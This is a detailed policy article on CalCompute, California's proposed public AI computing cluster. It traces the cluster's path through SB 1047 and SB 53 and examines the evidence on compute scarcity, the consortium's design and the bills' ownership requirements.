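# CalCompute: California's proposed public computing cluster for AI

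## What CalCompute is and the computing shortage behind it

CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster for artificial intelligence (AI) in California. Its backers want researchers, startups and public bodies to use it for AI work they could not otherwise afford. The proposal is in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Most of the law sets safety and transparency duties for companies that train the largest AI models, and one section orders only a plan for CalCompute. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, requires a temporary 14-member consortium to design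 the cluster and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. This duty begins only once the Legislature appropriates money for it.

### Chips, clusters and clouds

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power. An AI model consists largely of a huge set of adjustable numbers. Training it means repeatedly running data through those numbers and correcting them, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. SB 53 defines a "frontier" model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics that do thousands of small calculations at once. A cluster is a large number of GPUs connected so that they can work together quickly on a single job. Cloud services rent out parts of such clusters over the internet, often by the hour. Running a finished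 model also takes compute. Each answer needs little, but the total grows with the number of users.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate this rental business, as Natalie Foster, president of the advocacy group Economic Security Project, complained in a January 2025 commentary, CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. She wanted CalCompute to be a public option on the model of the US Postal Service, which competes with private carriers without replacing them. (The vocabulary is a trap here. In the trade, a "public cloud" is a commercial service open to any paying customer. In SB 53, "public" means roughly what it means in "public library".)

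A government that wants to provide compute can buy machines, rent capacity, or hand out credits.

Buying gives it the most control over who uses the machines and what happens to their data. It also leaves the government with the electricity bill, the staff and the job of replacing chips as they age. California already has a working example. Bruch (2026), in *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*, describes CENIC AIR, a shared academic network that had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses as of March 2026. Each college owns and houses its own hardware, while the San Diego Supercomputer Center and CENIC, the body that runs the state's education network, handle operations, security and user support for everyone. The centre's director, Frank Würthwein, gives the reason for splitting the work this way: only 14 of the state's more than 400 accredited colleges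 and universities are research-intensive institutions of the kind that might afford a team to do it alone. (Bruch works for the centre, so this is the operator's own account.)

If the state rents, it contracts for a block of a company's computing capacity and decides who gets time on it. The company handles construction and bears much of the risk that the hardware becomes obsolete, but the state has no machines when the contract ends. Credits go straight to users, who spend them on commercial clouds. They are the quickest option to set up and the easiest to stop, but they send public money to the firms whose position Foster wants to weaken.

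The statute favours ownership, requiring "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", but it does not specify the owner. The consortium is also to describe any partnerships or contracts with companies that it proposes. The law's preferred host is the University of California (UC), where some people are open to working with companies. Mandy Terrill, who oversees research computing at UC San Francisco, said a partnership with industry would help, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 24 April. She suggested that companies could build the system while the university supplied data and training for models. In Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist who works with the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, expects a mixture of new public machines and, probably, subsidies to commercial providers.

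### How a California bill moves

Much of the record on CalCompute comes from the Legislature, so its procedure matters. The legislator who carries a bill is its author, and an outside organisation that proposes or backs it is its sponsor. One or more policy committees hear the bill on its merits, and an appropriations committee reviews the expense if it would cost the state money. The full house then votes on the floor, the other house repeats these steps, and the first house must agree to any changes. Finally, the governor signs or vetoes the bill. SB 53 went through this process between 7 January and 29 September 2025, according to the dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A signed law still needs an appropriation, usually in the annual budget act, before any money is released, and it can go for years without one.

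Staff write an analysis of the bill for each committee that hears it, covering what the bill does, why its author wants it, and who supports or opposes it. One of these analyses contains the clearest official statement of why California might need a public cluster.

### The argument from scarcity

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for a hearing on 8 April 2025, argues that industry has so much more compute than universities that it now decides what AI research gets done. The evidence is a long quotation from a single Washington Post article of March 2024. Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all its work. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academia three, whereas in 2014 most breakthroughs had come from universities. Nearly 70 percent of people with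 AI doctorates ended up in private industry, up from 21 percent two decades earlier. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), said in the article that companies develop what is profitable, while the public sector exists to create public goods.

These numbers are now out of date, and the GPU comparison was always uneven because it set the planned stock of an entire company, which also has products to run, against the equipment of one research group at one university. Fairer comparisons still show a huge gap. In October 2025 Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, told Marketplace that even the best-resourced universities typically had a few hundred advanced GPUs, while the largest technology companies had hundreds of thousands or even millions. CENIC AIR has 1,044 GPUs spread over more than 20 campuses, about one for every 335 that Meta was planning to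 own in 2024.

An Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip Meta was then buying, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster of 350,000 GPUs would reach SB 53's frontier threshold in a little over eight days. CENIC AIR would take more than seven years, even if all its GPUs were H100s in one building, and Stanford's 68 GPUs would take about 116 years.

Industry accounted for over 90 percent of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The imbalance has probably just persisted, since the earlier count of 32 against three already gives industry 91 percent of the models from those two groups. The same report estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022, which compounds to a factor of about 36 over three years. At that pace, a public cluster of fixed size would start falling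 behind industry the day it opened.

HAI appears repeatedly in this evidence, and it is not a neutral party because Wald has called for government support for academic computing. That is a reason to ask whether researchers outside such institutes feel the same shortage, though not a reason to doubt the counts.

### What researchers said they lacked

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers, and the results are the best evidence against the scarcity argument. Micah Musser and colleagues published them in 2023 as *"The Main Resource is the Human"*. *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 conference paper from the same team (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues), gives the details. The team listed 27,172 US-based authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, plus 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and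 123 partial ones, mostly in June 2022. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

The survey asked each person about the project that had contributed most to their field in the past five years. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success. Only 52 percent gave that rating to large amounts of compute, about the same as for unique data. If a project's budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first spend on compute. Respondents also reported dropping projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

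Academics had spent less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in the GPU-hours used. They acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper and slower chips. The survey also casts doubt on what one of the Judiciary Committee's figures shows. People with doctorates are moving into industry, but CSET reports that most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave, and a cluster would do little about salaries.

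The claim that AI researchers in general are severely short of compute looks wrong, at least for 2022. That result may not apply directly to CalCompute, for several reasons.

The survey can understate the shortage because researchers adapt to the compute they have. One respondent wanted more but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher never has to abandon a project for lack of GPUs, and so looks unconstrained in the survey. Three quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason. Most people on the list the survey sampled from had already published at top venues, so the list missed researchers whom a lack of compute had kept out of those venues. Only 17 respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, although Foster and others want CalCompute to serve startups. Completed responses amounted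 to between one and two percent of the names on the list. Outsiders cannot reanalyse them because CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public archive, omits the raw data for reasons of research ethics.

However, the more compute people used, the more they worried about having enough, and the academics who used the most worried most. More academics than industry researchers also reported that their needs had exceeded their access over the previous two years. Gelles and colleagues accept that a lack of compute was holding back progress on large general-purpose models, but they thought this affected a small minority of researchers.

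Other work they cite suggests the same about research near the frontier. In 2020, Ahmed and Wahed argued that elite universities had been crowding less prestigious ones out of the top AI conferences since 2012, partly because of unequal access to compute. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues described the especially high computational barrier to entry for large generative models. However, outsiders have sometimes reproduced industry results later at much lower cost.

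The main question is how small that minority still is. Musser (2023) urged policymakers to respond to the whole field and not to a few "important but anomalous language models". That was reasonable advice about a survey that closed months before the release of ChatGPT, but it is much less useful now that those models are the centre of the field. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, also from 2023, said that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. It may well have slowed. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute in the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Growth of 3.3 times a year is much slower, if the two figures are comparable at all, but even at that rate a university falls further behind every year. No one seems to have repeated the survey, and a new one could easily produce different results.

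Some research also requires large amounts of compute, no matter how talented the researchers are. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, told Marketplace that all commercial frontier models are closed to some degree, so outsiders cannot examine their inner workings to test, for example, how to stop a model from giving bioweapon instructions. To study that, her group, which runs on grants and donated cloud services, had to build its own models from scratch. The problem has grown, and Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. A public cluster would let more people build substitutes large enough to be worth studying, though it would not open the commercial systems themselves.

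### What falling prices change

Compute has in one sense become cheap very fast, although everything above treats it as something that stays expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

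For anyone who only needs to use a model, that considerably weakens the case for a state cluster. A public agency or small company content with what models could do in early 2025 can now buy that for almost nothing. Heavy use can still be expensive, though. California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million that run through 2029, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). The state's community colleges want $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which they expect to cost a fraction of what commercial products do. Privacy is also part of the appeal, and lower prices for commercial models don't provide it.

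Falling prices help much less with training frontier models. Epoch's figure tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability, but the frontier keeps moving, and developers have used their efficiency gains to build more capable models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a summary page for the 2026 index, reports that training compute has continued to rise. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the clusters that produce frontier models as "available to only a handful of firms and states". California might conceivably be able to obtain such a cluster, but SB 53 does not commit it to one on that scale.

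A modest cluster could plausibly change the work between those two, which is training models some way behind the frontier and studying their internals, as EleutherAI does. Falling costs help the case for a public cluster here, because better methods let the same GPUs produce a more capable model each year. Lower costs also affect the choice between owning and renting. Whoever owns the machines gets the gains from better software for free, but has to buy new chips to get the gains from better hardware.

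When the CSET survey asked researchers which kinds of government help would be useful, more picked grants (325) than government compute (268). Gelles and colleagues warn that a cluster open to researchers in general could widen the gap between heavy users of compute and everyone else, because heavy users are the most eager to get more. SB 53 leaves that problem to the consortium, which must recommend a process for choosing the users and projects that CalCompute would support.

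## SB 1047 in 2024: public compute and safety rules in one bill

CalCompute first appeared near the end of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. Most of the bill dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The Legislature passed it at the end of August. It had amended the bill ten times, going by the versions listed in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

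The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), put safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. Before training, a developer had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully and write a safety protocol. The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. For violations that caused harm or imminent danger, the Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations.

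### From a cluster to a plan for one

The original bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required the Department of Technology to commission consultants "to create a public cloud computing cluster". The cluster would focus primarily on research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models, and on "fostering equitable innovation". The consultants would come from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector. They would study existing cloud providers and their prices, devise a way to choose projects, and consider what harm those projects might do later. They would also determine what computing power and expertise California could call on in an emergency, such as a natural disaster. The department could accept private donations, but this version already required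 a budget act to provide funding before any work could start.

This section barely changed for five months. The only substantive difference in the 3 July version, in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is that private universities could also supply consultants. The header of the final bill, in LegiPlex's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists only two later amendments, on 19 and 22 August, so one of them must have added the consortium.

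The final text dropped the consultants, the emergency study, and the process for weighing later harms. It required a 14-member consortium in the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to write a framework for CalCompute by 1 January 2026 and to make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within UC. Safety research was no longer the main focus. Instead, the framework was to advance AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable".

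Wiener had agreed to move CalCompute from the Department of Technology to California's university system, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June. This explains UC's role, but not why a duty to create a cluster was reduced to a duty to describe one.

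The most likely explanation is the cost to the state. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for costly bills, on 7 August and passed it 11 to 3 on 15 August on condition of amendments, according to FastDemocracy's log of actions (2024). The August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, the office that would have overseen developers, which is consistent with a general effort to reduce that cost. This is an inference from the timing, and Wiener may have had other reasons.

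SB 53 reused the August version almost unchanged. The opening of its CalCompute section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, matches SB 1047's except for two trivial wording changes. SB 53 kept the owned platform, the preference for UC and the need for an appropriation. It made the deadline a year later and added that the consortium dissolves once it has reported.

### What the policy committees made of it

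The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a 38-page analysis for a hearing on 2 April, covers CalCompute more fully. It summarises the provision in about a page and discusses it in two or three more, much of which is a long quotation from the Washington Post article that staff later reused for SB 53. It discusses the developers' safety duties for about ten pages.

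Staff liked the idea but worried that the larger industry would co-opt the cluster, so they suggested that Wiener add transparency and accountability measures. They also quoted the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI and supported the bill. The institute warned that private money for CalCompute would probably come from the companies the bill was meant to regulate, which could then gain influence over the project and later regulation. It asked for limits on donors and priority for public funds.

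The early drafts had a serious flaw because they placed both CalCompute and the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, which could then have been overseeing AI companies while accepting their donations. Amendments in June moved the division to GovOps, and the August text allowed UC, instead of a state department, to take donations for the cluster. The final bill still set no limits on donors, but it required the consortium to describe in detail any partnerships or contracts it proposed with companies.

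CalCompute takes up about one page of the Assembly committee's 36-page analysis, mostly a list that closely follows the Senate summary. The analysis reprints much of the bill but leaves out the CalCompute section. Staff were concentrating on their own amendments, nearly all of which concerned the safety duties, so the brevity doesn't mean they disliked the cluster. Still, the Legislature's policy staff gave a potentially expensive public project very little scrutiny. Neither analysis mentions that the section would take effect only after an appropriation. The Assembly analysis says without qualification that the bill "creates CalCompute", and a legislator who read only that could easily have thought a cluster would be built.

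### The case for one bill

SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of the Economic Security Project's advocacy arm. CalCompute mattered most to Economic Security California Action, whose press release for the bill's introduction, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), described the public cloud before the safety rules.

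The argument for combining public compute and safety rules began with market power. Teri Olle, the group's director, said in the release that a handful of corporations dominated AI and that people with brilliant ideas could not get the computing power to pursue them. Her group added, in a passage the Senate committee quoted, that the three dominant cloud companies also controlled access to large models. The scarcity figures are good evidence of a large gap in computing power, even if most researchers in 2022 didn't feel it.

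Olle then argued that companies seeking market dominance build different technology from people trying to serve the public, and that AI developed for the public would itself be a safeguard against corporate abuse. Wiener similarly said that giving startups, researchers and community groups access to AI development would "help align large-scale AI systems with the values and needs of California communities". If he is right, wide access is a kind of safety measure, and it makes sense to put it in a safety bill.

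This is the weakest step in the argument. A community group that trains its own model on a public cluster gets a model that suits it better, but that doesn't change the systems at OpenAI or Google. Neither Wiener nor Olle explained how it would. Competition might change them if public models became good enough to draw users away, but that would take a far bigger cluster than anyone had proposed.

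Independent safety research is a much more convincing link between public compute and safety rules. Outsiders with enough compute could test large models, find dangers that developers had missed or chosen not to look for, and give regulators evidence to check company claims against. The original bill made this kind of research CalCompute's main purpose. The August amendments removed that purpose, which had been the best reason to combine the two in one bill.

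Early versions of SB 1047 banned price discrimination and required cloud companies and developers of the largest models to publish uniform prices. Economic Security California Action had defended these rules as a way to help small firms, but the final text also dropped them. That left a plan for CalCompute as most of what remained of the bill's effort to open up the market.

### The case for splitting it

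The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in San Francisco, favored CalCompute but very little else in the bill. In a letter of 26 March, EFF (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it to focus on the cluster.

The letter argues first that the bill's goals were "broad, unwieldy, and difficult to address in a single measure", and second that its safety duties were too vague to follow. The draft defined a safety incident partly as a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" without defining either half of the phrase, and it covered any other threat of "comparable severity" without specifying who would judge. EFF expected that only the richest companies could cope with these rules. If so, the safety rules would have strengthened the companies that CalCompute was supposed to counterbalance.

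EFF also doubted that developers could make a model safe in advance, because harm depends on how people use it. It used an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment that comes with it, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails.

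The phishing example is a good one, but it doesn't apply well to the harms the bill addressed, because detailed help with a biological weapon is dangerous in a way that a message about an urgent deadline is not. The complaint about vagueness was stronger, and later amendments addressed some of it. They removed the phrase about unsafe behaviour and the perjury penalty for false certifications, and they excluded small developers by setting a $100 million cost floor. They kept the catch-all for comparable harms and a rule that operators of large clusters keep customer records for seven years, which EFF had opposed on privacy grounds. In June, the Assembly committee still listed EFF under "support if amended".

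EFF also wanted the state to fund CalCompute fully and keep it free of contracts or "secretive agreements" with the companies it would compete against. The final bill did not guarantee funding or prohibit such contracts.

Some academics also opposed the bill, although CalCompute was meant partly for them. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had campaigned for a federal research cloud, and the Senate analysis includes her warning that the public sector was falling behind. In Fortune in August 2024, she argued against SB 1047, saying its liability and shutdown rules would discourage companies from releasing the open models that academic research depends on. The Assembly committee had already partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. But developers still had to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models, so a cautious company might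 well have released less. The state chamber of commerce led the industry opposition, and its newsletter reported letters against the bill from AI researchers at seven UC campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California (CalChamber 2024).

The committee analyses quote nobody making two other natural objections: that the state should not run computing infrastructure at all, and that CalCompute was a sweetener to help pass unpopular regulation. This is weak evidence about what people thought, since the analyses print only short extracts from letters. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the safety duties but commended the inclusion of CalCompute. If anyone intended the cluster as a sweetener, it did not win over either the Chamber of Progress or EFF.

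### Whether either half needed the other

The public compute and safety provisions of SB 1047 were almost entirely separate legally. The bill had a severability clause, so a court could have struck down one part and left the rest in force. The safety duties did not depend on an appropriation for CalCompute, and the CalCompute consortium could have done its work without them.

The safety rules would hardly have affected CalCompute either. They required cluster operators to check the identity of customers using enough compute to train a covered model. But the bill counted a "computing cluster" only if its theoretical peak was at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, depending on the numerical precision. CENIC AIR, the shared academic network, has at most about 2 percent of that number. The duty also applied only to a "person", which the bill defined by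 listing individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization", so a cluster run by a state department would probably have been exempt at any size. Whether a UC cluster would have been exempt is less clear, because UC's governing Regents are legally a corporation.

CalCompute also did not make up for any burden from the safety duties. Wiener told the Senate committee that the duties applied to a very small handful of developers and that the vast majority of AI startups would have none. If he was right, the startups that CalCompute was supposed to help had no burden to offset. Even if EFF was right about the burden, a share of a modest public cluster would have done little to relieve it.

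It is less clear whether CalCompute needed the safety rules politically. A separate 2024 bill, SB 893 by Senator Steve Padilla, proposed a state hub where agencies, universities and companies would work together on AI research. It passed the Senate 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Research Hub* (2024), while SB 1047 passed 32 to 1. So a public AI project could pass the Senate without safety rules. But a research hub is much easier to vote for than a large computing cluster, and CalCompute may have gained from the attention and sponsors that the safety rules attracted.

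### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). In his veto message, he mainly criticised the use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that these criteria could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, while holding large ones to strict standards even in routine uses. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

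A California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but must accept or reject the rest as a whole. SB 1047 contained no spending items, so Newsom could not have kept CalCompute while rejecting the safety duties. Pairing the two made the cluster depend on a dispute that had almost nothing to do with public compute. The veto does not show whether he would have signed a bill for CalCompute alone.

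Even with the governor's signature, the bill would not have produced a cluster. The consortium could not start without an appropriation, and the next annual budget was due in mid-2025, which would have left the consortium about six months to write its report.

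## SB 53 in 2025: the consortium and its passage into law

Wiener brought CalCompute back in SB 53 in early 2025, at first leaving out nearly all of SB 1047's safety rules. He told a Senate committee on 25 March that he had carried over two parts of SB 1047 that Newsom's veto message had not criticised (transcript in CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, 2025). One was CalCompute, and the other protected whistleblowers at companies that had used at least $100 million of compute to train a model. Those companies could not punish employees for telling the authorities about a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

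Nobody spoke against the bill at that hearing. The committee, chaired by Steve Padilla, who had carried the research hub bill the year before, passed it 13 to 0. The Judiciary Committee passed it by the same margin on 8 April. Its staff listed 16 supporters and no opponents. Most were AI safety groups, and the list included neither UC nor any labour union. The full Senate approved the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May.

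### The summer amendments

On the day he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom announced a working group on frontier AI. One of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had argued against that bill. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener added several of its recommendations to SB 53 in early July. The amended bill would require the largest developers to publish how they managed catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. By August, the bill's official subject line, which had begun with "CalCompute", read "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

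At a hearing on 16 July, the state chamber of commerce (CalChamber) and the industry group TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it, and the Chamber of Progress and the Bay Area Council also opposed it. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Wiener negotiated with industry and the governor's office over the summer and weakened the new duties in September. He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly privacy committee's September analysis still listed nine opponents, along with more than 50 supporters, now including UC, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, and the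 AI developer Anthropic. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The privacy committee passed the bill 10 to 0 in July and the amended version 12 to 1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it the next day. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written before the roll call was available, gives a provisional count of 45 to 7. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

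### Did anyone object to CalCompute?

The industry groups that opposed SB 53 apparently did not object to CalCompute. At the July hearing, Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress said, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill." Neither of the opposition letters printed in the legislative analyses criticises CalCompute. In a joint letter, reprinted at length in the September analysis, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the bill looked at a developer's size rather than the risk of its models, ignored companies that modify other companies' models, endangered trade secrets, gave one industry its own whistleblower law and set penalties too high. The Chamber of Progress objected in its own letter, printed in the Senate floor analysis, to the definition of catastrophic risk, the threshold for coverage and the paperwork.

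The part of the joint letter that staff kept contains no complaint about the cluster, though the beginning and end, which they cut, could have included one. The same groups also raised no complaint about it when they testified in July.

SB 53 drew no recorded opposition when it combined CalCompute with whistleblower protections, but drew plenty after transparency duties were added. The lack of recorded opposition in spring is weaker evidence than it looks about the effect of pairing public compute with safety rules. The trade groups' complaint about a whistleblower law for a single industry applied just as well in March, when none of them had registered it. Wiener had also indicated early in the year that he was waiting for the working group, so lobbyists had good reason to save their effort for the bill that would follow. Singleton's remark is better evidence because he separated the two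 parts himself.

Opponents objected to the new duties, not to CalCompute. The sequence of events doesn't show whether CalCompute needed those duties to pass, because the bill that reached Newsom differed in substance from the one the Senate had approved in May. UC and the unions may have joined because of the cluster, the safety rules, or simply because the bill had become important. Newsom signed a CalCompute section nearly identical to the one he had vetoed, which suggests he had no strong objection to it, but he might also have accepted it as a minor part of a safety law he wanted.

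### What section 11546.8 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the CalCompute provision in section 11546.8 of the Government Code. The provision hardly changed while Wiener rewrote the rest of the bill. The early text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), already has the same wording on the platform and the report.

The section establishes a consortium within GovOps to write "a framework for the creation of" the cluster. As in SB 1047, the framework must advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". At a minimum, it must aim to support research and innovation for the public good and to promote "equitable innovation" by giving more people access to computing power.

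The stated aims do not include safety research. As late as September, Wiener still described the cluster in a written statement to the committees as one "that will conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large models. That is close to the cluster's original purpose in SB 1047, which the Legislature had removed a year earlier. The consortium could still recommend safety research as a use, but it is not required to.

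The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that CalCompute is established within UC "to the extent possible". The soft wording probably reflects UC's independence, since the state constitution gives its Regents broad control over the university. UC could also decline to host the cluster. CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", people to operate and maintain it, and people to support and train its users. User support and training matter for small colleges, which may have nobody who knows how to run a job on a GPU cluster.

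The consortium's report to the Legislature must have seven parts:

1. a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure California already has
2. the cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of funding
3. recommendations on governance and ongoing operation
4. recommendations on how people may use it, including a process for choosing users and projects
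5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce, with "equitable pathways" to strengthen it
6. a detailed description of any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with companies and other nongovernmental bodies
7. recommendations on giving priority to the current public sector workforce

The Secretary of Government Operations, who runs GovOps, appoints eight of the 14 members. Four of these eight represent UC, other public and private research institutions, and national laboratories. The other four are experts in technology and AI who provide technical assistance. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations". The Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups with relevant expertise, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

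### Could the state rent the cluster?

The section never defines "fully owned and hosted" or names the owner. Every cluster belongs to somebody, and one belonging entirely to Amazon would literally be "fully owned", so the phrase adds a requirement only if it means ownership by the public body that runs CalCompute, probably UC or the state. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of both bills, told legislators at three hearings that CalCompute would be "publicly owned and operated". That is probably the natural reading of the section, though it doesn't use those words.

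On that reading, the state could not meet the requirement with rented capacity or commercial cloud credits alone, but it could use a mixture of public machines and commercial capacity, as Hajishirzi expected. CalCompute must include an owned platform but is "not limited to" one, and the sixth part of the report would make little sense if the law ruled out contracts with technology companies. The consortium has to show that any contracts it proposes comply with the preference for UC and the platform requirement.

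The law sets no minimum size for the owned part, so a few dozen GPUs on a campus, with a far larger block of rented capacity behind them, would arguably comply. Such an arrangement would undercut one of Olle's main arguments, that public infrastructure would give California some technological independence. She attributed this argument to the Little Hoover Commission, the state's independent oversight body, whose report on AI had made public compute its top recommendation.

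"Hosted" is less clear, because the industry often uses it for a service that a vendor runs on its own machines. If it means that the public owner must house the equipment, state-owned GPUs in a commercial data centre might not qualify. CENIC AIR's campus-owned machines would fit that meaning better. Terrill's suggestion that companies build a system for the university could also fit if UC ended up owning the system.

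### Who gets a say

Wiener told the July hearing that CalCompute would give researchers and startups access to increasingly expensive compute. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, also promised startups access in a letter with allied groups. But section 11546.8 does not contain the word "startup" or reserve a seat for one. A framework limited to university researchers could satisfy both stated aims if the consortium read "equitable innovation" narrowly.

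There is a reasonable case for leaving startups out of the consortium, since a founder with a seat would help write the rules for allocating a resource that the founder's own company might want, and the Secretary can still choose founders as technical experts. But universities have the same conflict of interest and do get seats. UC is the preferred host, its researchers are likely users, and its representatives may help decide how the cluster is governed and who gets time on it. The section also doesn't stop the Secretary from giving a technical seat to someone from a cloud company that hopes to win a contract, although general state conflict-of-interest rules might prevent this.

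UC has stated its support but given little explanation. Its representative at the July hearing gave only his name and position, as the rules for additional witnesses required. Wiener said at that hearing that some people at UC, speaking for themselves, had been positive about hosting the cluster. On 11 September he told the committee that more than one California campus had asked to host it, according to CalMatters' transcript. Competition between campuses could produce better proposals, but it could also turn the choice of site into a contest for a prize, with members from the rival campuses on the body that makes the recommendation.

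Smaller colleges have less protection. The four academic seats are for "academic research institutions" and national laboratories, and none is reserved for community colleges or California State University. According to Würthwein, these colleges are the least able to afford computing resources on their own.

Labour did better than startups or small colleges. Unions get three seats, two of the report's seven parts concern the workforce, and the consortium must follow all relevant labour laws. The California Federation of Labor Unions registered its support in July without giving reasons, so its views on the cluster are unknown. Critics could fairly question giving unions as many seats as public-interest advocates on a body designing a computer. One answer is that the law requires staff to run the machines and help users, and the state's choice between public employees and contractors will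 affect the cost and quality of that service. The consortium may not set much of an example, since GovOps expected contract workers to handle the consortium's own workload because the deadline was so short, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis.

Members receive expenses but no pay. This costs little and is probably tolerable for a temporary body, especially if contractors do most of the research. But it favours people whose employers will let them attend on salary, such as professors, union officials and staff of large companies, over founders of small firms and volunteers from community groups.

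The section names no chair and sets no quorum, voting rule or deadline for appointments. The Secretary answers to the governor and appoints eight of the members, a majority, so the administration's appointees could outvote all of the Legislature's. However, the consortium only makes recommendations, which legislators can ignore.

The consortium dissolves as soon as GovOps submits its report, which prevents a planning committee from becoming a permanent agency. But legislators then can't send the plan back to it for revision, and nobody has a continuing duty to defend the plan or carry it out. Dissolving the consortium a year after submission would have cost very little and left someone to answer questions.

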